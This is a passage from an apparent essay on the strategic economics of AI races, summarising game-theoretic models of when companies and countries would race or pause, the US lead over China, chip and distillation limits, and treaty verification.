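Even companies that care only about profit may pace themselves without a law, because a catastrophe would end their profits. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances steadily. There is danger whenever the more advanced company is ahead of that knowledge. The companies race if the danger is low and, in the equilibria the paper compares, pace themselves if it is high. In between, either can happen, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

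Suppose racing raises both companies' profits by 20 percent a year, and safety advances half as fast as the companies do when they race. If they start level with safety, slowing down to match it raises profits by only 10 percent a year. Slowing down is still worth more to them than racing if racing carries a steady annual chance of catastrophe of at least 10 percent. Society would want them to slow down at a much lower risk, because the companies count only their own profits.

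Companies also have to be able to see what their rivals do. A company that can hide its newest models can build a larger lead before anyone responds, which makes breaking an understanding more tempting. In *Racing to Ruin*, where stopping is permanent, companies that can immediately see when the other stops will both stop by a definite point. If they find out too slowly, racing until disaster can become self-sustaining. In one version of the model, they race until disaster in every equilibrium if each has too little trust that the other is rational.

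Armstrong and colleagues find that information makes a race more dangerous, but they study a different kind of information. Their teams learn how capable their rivals are, so they can judge how many precautions to drop. Fudenberg and Koh's companies learn whether a rival has stopped, which makes it safer to stop themselves. An auditor who confirms that a company has halted its training runs may therefore do more good than one who publishes how far ahead it is.

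### The argument for racing China

A government could impose a common rule on its own companies, but it has rivals too. Leopold Aschenbrenner, Trammell's co-author, argued in 2024 that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes him calling the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful".

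Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, trace the case for racing to four assumptions:

1. Developers can build AGI soon.
2. Whoever controls it first will be able to dominate everyone else.
3. A country's security depends on who that is.
4. Other countries are racing or probably will.

Supporters also use the usual arguments for speed, and add that a small lead could become decisive once AI speeds up its own development.

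On this view, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate it with payoffs of 3 each if both countries hold back and 2 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 0).

The payoffs change if racing makes a catastrophe likely for everyone. Suppose each country gets −1 if both race, and a country that races alone gets only 2 because it may still lose control of its AI. Each country then does better by holding back, whatever its rival does. The dispute is therefore largely about how dangerous racing is and how much the winner would gain.

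Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think racing to build AGI increases several dangers. The AI could be misaligned, a government or small group could use it to seize power, and a country could start a war to avoid falling behind. They also doubt that the first country to build AGI could completely dominate the others. They concede that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but argue that countries can influence whether their opponents race.

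*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes two ways a race could lead to war. Governments can count missiles but can't easily measure AI capabilities, so both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win. A country might also fear that a rival's AI would soon be able to find its submarines or shoot down its missiles, and so be quicker to strike first. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures would probably protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. That would make a first strike less tempting, and it would weaken the main reason to race, since the winner couldn't dominate a nuclear power.

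### When a moratorium serves a country's own interest

Researchers who model the race between countries disagree about whether fear of catastrophe can stop it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that when the winner takes nearly everything, racing is the only rational strategy, even with existential risk. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that two self-interested countries may both prefer a moratorium if they think losing control would be bad enough.

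In their model, each country either races, with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its system completely safe. Let C be how bad a catastrophe is, measured against the value of winning safely. A country whose rival pauses should pause too if

C ≥ W/0.15 × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1

If its rival races, it should still pause if

C ≥ 0.85W/0.15 × (e^B − 1) × q − 1

W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and q is the chance that the rival would win if both made the same choice. B measures how much racing improves a country's odds, and it is smaller when the technology is more uncertain. The table gives results for four cases.

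| Situation | Both countries race | Either both race or both pause | Both countries pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level, winner takes all | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| Level, loser keeps 30 percent of the value | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |
| Level, winner takes all, more uncertainty | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |
| One country ahead, with an 80 percent chance of winning | Below 2.9 | None | Above 3.1 |

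In the middle column, each country wants to pause if it expects the other to, so diplomacy and inspections can lead both to pause by building trust. In the last row, between 2.9 and 3.1, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. Above 3.1, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard's best response is to pause too.

The model may overstate the appeal of a moratorium, because in it a pause removes all the danger and one of the countries can still win afterwards. If a pause left some risk, countries would have less reason to choose it. The result also depends on how bad leaders think a catastrophe would be (C). Roussel and colleagues think concern is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments set up after a 2023 summit in Britain. These suggest that leaders have heard the warnings, but they don't show that any leader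 thinks a catastrophe would be three times as bad as winning would be good.

### How long the American lead would last

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is four to eight months ahead of China in AI capability. It expects that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of China's progress comes from American work. Chinese developers use algorithms discovered in the United States and train their models on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation.

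If China needed a year to make the progress it now makes in four to eight months, it would be advancing at between a third and two thirds of its present speed. So somebody else would probably still build the next generation of models, but considerably later. Advances by American companies help China catch up, which weakens the argument that those companies must keep advancing to stay ahead.

The effect of slowing down also depends on the risk of theft. The project says American companies are far from being able to protect their models from foreign governments. If they raced to superhuman AI now, China might steal it almost immediately. Slowing down while improving security could therefore leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most. If security didn't improve, an early slowdown would use up part of the lead.

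Limits on chip exports can also lengthen a lead, because they restrict a rival's computing power. A government that wants to win can use them to get further ahead, and one that wants to slow down can use the extra months for safety. But the rival can't easily tell which the government intends, and may conclude that it has to race. Limits on distillation have the same drawback, and they don't stop Chinese researchers from making their own discoveries.

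Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, the fourth assumption behind the case for racing fails for now, and an American race could turn China into the opponent it is meant to defeat. But the American government has given China little reason to expect restraint. President Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insists that the United States will stay in the lead.

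The AI Futures Project thinks American rules alone could gain about a year, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades. Under such an agreement, as in the draft treaty from MIRI's researchers, each side would need to check the other's data centres and look for hidden ones. That is harder than auditing American companies, because a government can tamper with equipment or interfere with its supply. The AI Futures Project recommends developing monitoring hardware now, so that countries can act quickly if they later decide to cooperate.

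### Researchers, companies and governments

Most researchers can change little except when superintelligence arrives, because a company can usually replace them and its rivals won't notice. Whether their work does good or harm then depends mainly on whether superintelligence would be safer if it came later. A researcher with rare skills has a larger effect, and one who would make a company noticeably more careful might do good even if they also sped it up slightly. Few people can be confident that they are in that position. Moving from capability work to safety work is a better bet if there are fewer good candidates for safety jobs.

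A leading company can't easily claim to be replaceable while telling investors that it has abilities its rivals lack. If it slows down alone, it may lose the market and reduce the risk by much less than a common rule would. In the models, it has better options than racing or quitting. It can support a rule that binds everyone, promise to slow down as long as its rivals do, and let outsiders check that it does. A new company has a weaker case for joining the race, even if it is careful, because extra competitors usually make the others take more risks. In Gan's model, a fourth company that behaved like the existing three would raise the risk from 75 to 81 percent.

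The American government has less reason than any other actor to argue that someone else will advance AI if it holds back. It can slow all the leading American companies at once, so none of them loses its place to another, and China would take about a year to catch up. It can also let them speed up again if China gets close. A temporary American slowdown is therefore much less risky than a slowdown by one company, provided the government uses the time to improve safety and security. The Chinese government can't gain time this way by stopping alone, because American companies are already ahead. But it could make an American slowdown easier to justify by letting inspectors confirm that China wasn't using the time to catch up.
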